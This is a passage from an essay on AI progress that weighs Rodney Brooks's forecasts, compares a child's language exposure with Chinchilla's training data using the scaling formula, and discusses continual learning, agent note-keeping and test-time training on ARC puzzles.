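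The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who answered *The Bitter Lesson*, expects the physical world to remain difficult for much longer. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that humanoid robots' hands will still be "pathetic" compared with human ones after 2036. He also notes that today's networks use a type of unit that researchers had developed by 1960. He expects academics to find several promising alternatives over the next ten years, but no clear winner. A robot with today's networks and nearly human dexterity would refute the first prediction. It would also make the second less interesting, because the old units would have proved good enough.

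His record makes these forecasts somewhat more credible. At the start of 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published the key paper. He counts this as correct because the Transformer paper appeared in June 2017 and language models became generally accepted in 2023. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, and the date is right only if arrival means public acceptance, since GPT-3 came out in 2020. If new ideas usually take this long to be noticed, the method that today's critics are looking for may already have been published.

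### How much text a child needs

A child who hears or reads 20,000 words a day would take in about 110 million words by the age of 15. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is nearly 10,000 times as many. Sutskever grants that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model does, but says that the teenager's knowledge is deeper and that the teenager doesn't make the same mistakes.

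The Chinchilla formula gives an idea of how badly present methods would do with a child's supply of text. The 110 million words are about 146 million tokens, for which the data penalty is

410.7 / (1.46 × 10^8)^0.28 = 2.13,

compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla. Even an infinitely large network would then have a loss of 3.82, and would typically give the right token a probability of about 2%, instead of Chinchilla's 14%. This stretches the formula well beyond the networks it was fitted to, and assumes that training goes through the text only once. Still, a loss that high is a long way from fluent speech, and extra compute spent on a larger network could not bring it down.

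Defenders of scaling can answer that children do not start from nothing. But if Kurzweil was roughly right that the genome has about 25 million bytes for the brain, evolution can have passed on only a tiny fraction of the information in Chinchilla's training text. That text takes up more than five trillion bytes, over 200,000 times as much. The genome could still hold a good learning rule and a useful initial structure, which Sutskever thinks people have and the networks lack.

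Children also learn from what they see and hear, which a count of words leaves out. Sutskever mentions a remark by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that young people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, but by then they have been looking at the world for years. Yet Sutskever recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house, where there was little variety to learn from.

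A more practical answer is that inefficient learning matters less when one can copy the result. A company trains a model once and millions of people use it, as Moravec imagined for his factory computer, so the company can justify training it on 10,000 times as much text as a child encounters. This works for subjects that people have written a lot about, but it helps little with a language that has few good texts, such as Maltese, or with a skill that nobody has written down.

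Sutskever raises the possibility that human neurons do more computation than people think, and that this may partly explain why people learn so well. If so, some of the gap would come from a shortage of compute, which would weaken his case and make the old dispute over the brain's processing power relevant again.

### Learning after training

Patel estimates that a new employee usually becomes useful within about six months and keeps learning after that. A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training. Sutskever thinks the ability to keep learning is so important that he has changed his idea of superintelligence. He now pictures something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job.

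Simply continuing the training can damage a network's old abilities, because adjusting it for a new task changes connections that those abilities also use. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton considers it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that repeatedly resets a few little-used units so that the network can keep learning. He and his former student Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. Their goal is a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as the brain uses.

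Sutton now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's model of it will always be approximate and need updating. If they are right, no amount of training in advance can replace learning while in use. But they have a company to promote, and a working system would be better evidence than a confident forecast. Such a system would have to learn one task after another for months without forgetting the earlier ones, at a scale comparable to that of the leading language models.

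Defenders reply that a model can learn without changing its connection strengths, by keeping what it has learned in its prompt or in notes. This works over short periods, as GPT-3's use of examples and Astra's games suggest. Over longer periods, the amount of material becomes a problem. An employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words each working day handles about 2.5 million words in six months. A model would have to reprocess all of that text each time it was needed, or condense it and risk losing important details.

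Researchers are trying to make the notes more reliable. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that rates its confidence in each note from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a rule it has confirmed repeatedly. The agent also reviews its notes whenever it loses a game or reaches a new level. The ratings are meant to stop a false belief from dominating later decisions, which can easily happen when a model treats its earlier guesses as facts.

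Others do change the connection strengths, but only briefly. In test-time training, a program trains the network a little further on a puzzle's examples before the network answers it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, scored 24.03%. The winning team, NVARC, built on a 2024 system that used test-time training, and added a large amount of synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program makes up. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". It clearly helped on these puzzles, but they are a small, artificial domain in which a program can produce realistic examples.

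Patel expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors that will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. This is a version of the compute-first view in which AI systems do the research. Sutton and Patel could therefore agree on what the final learning algorithm will look like but disagree on whether language models help people find it. Sutskever complains that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so that there are now more companies than ideas. If he is right, the large computers that the forecasters wanted may for some years have made researchers less likely to look for a better algorithm, because the existing one kept improving.
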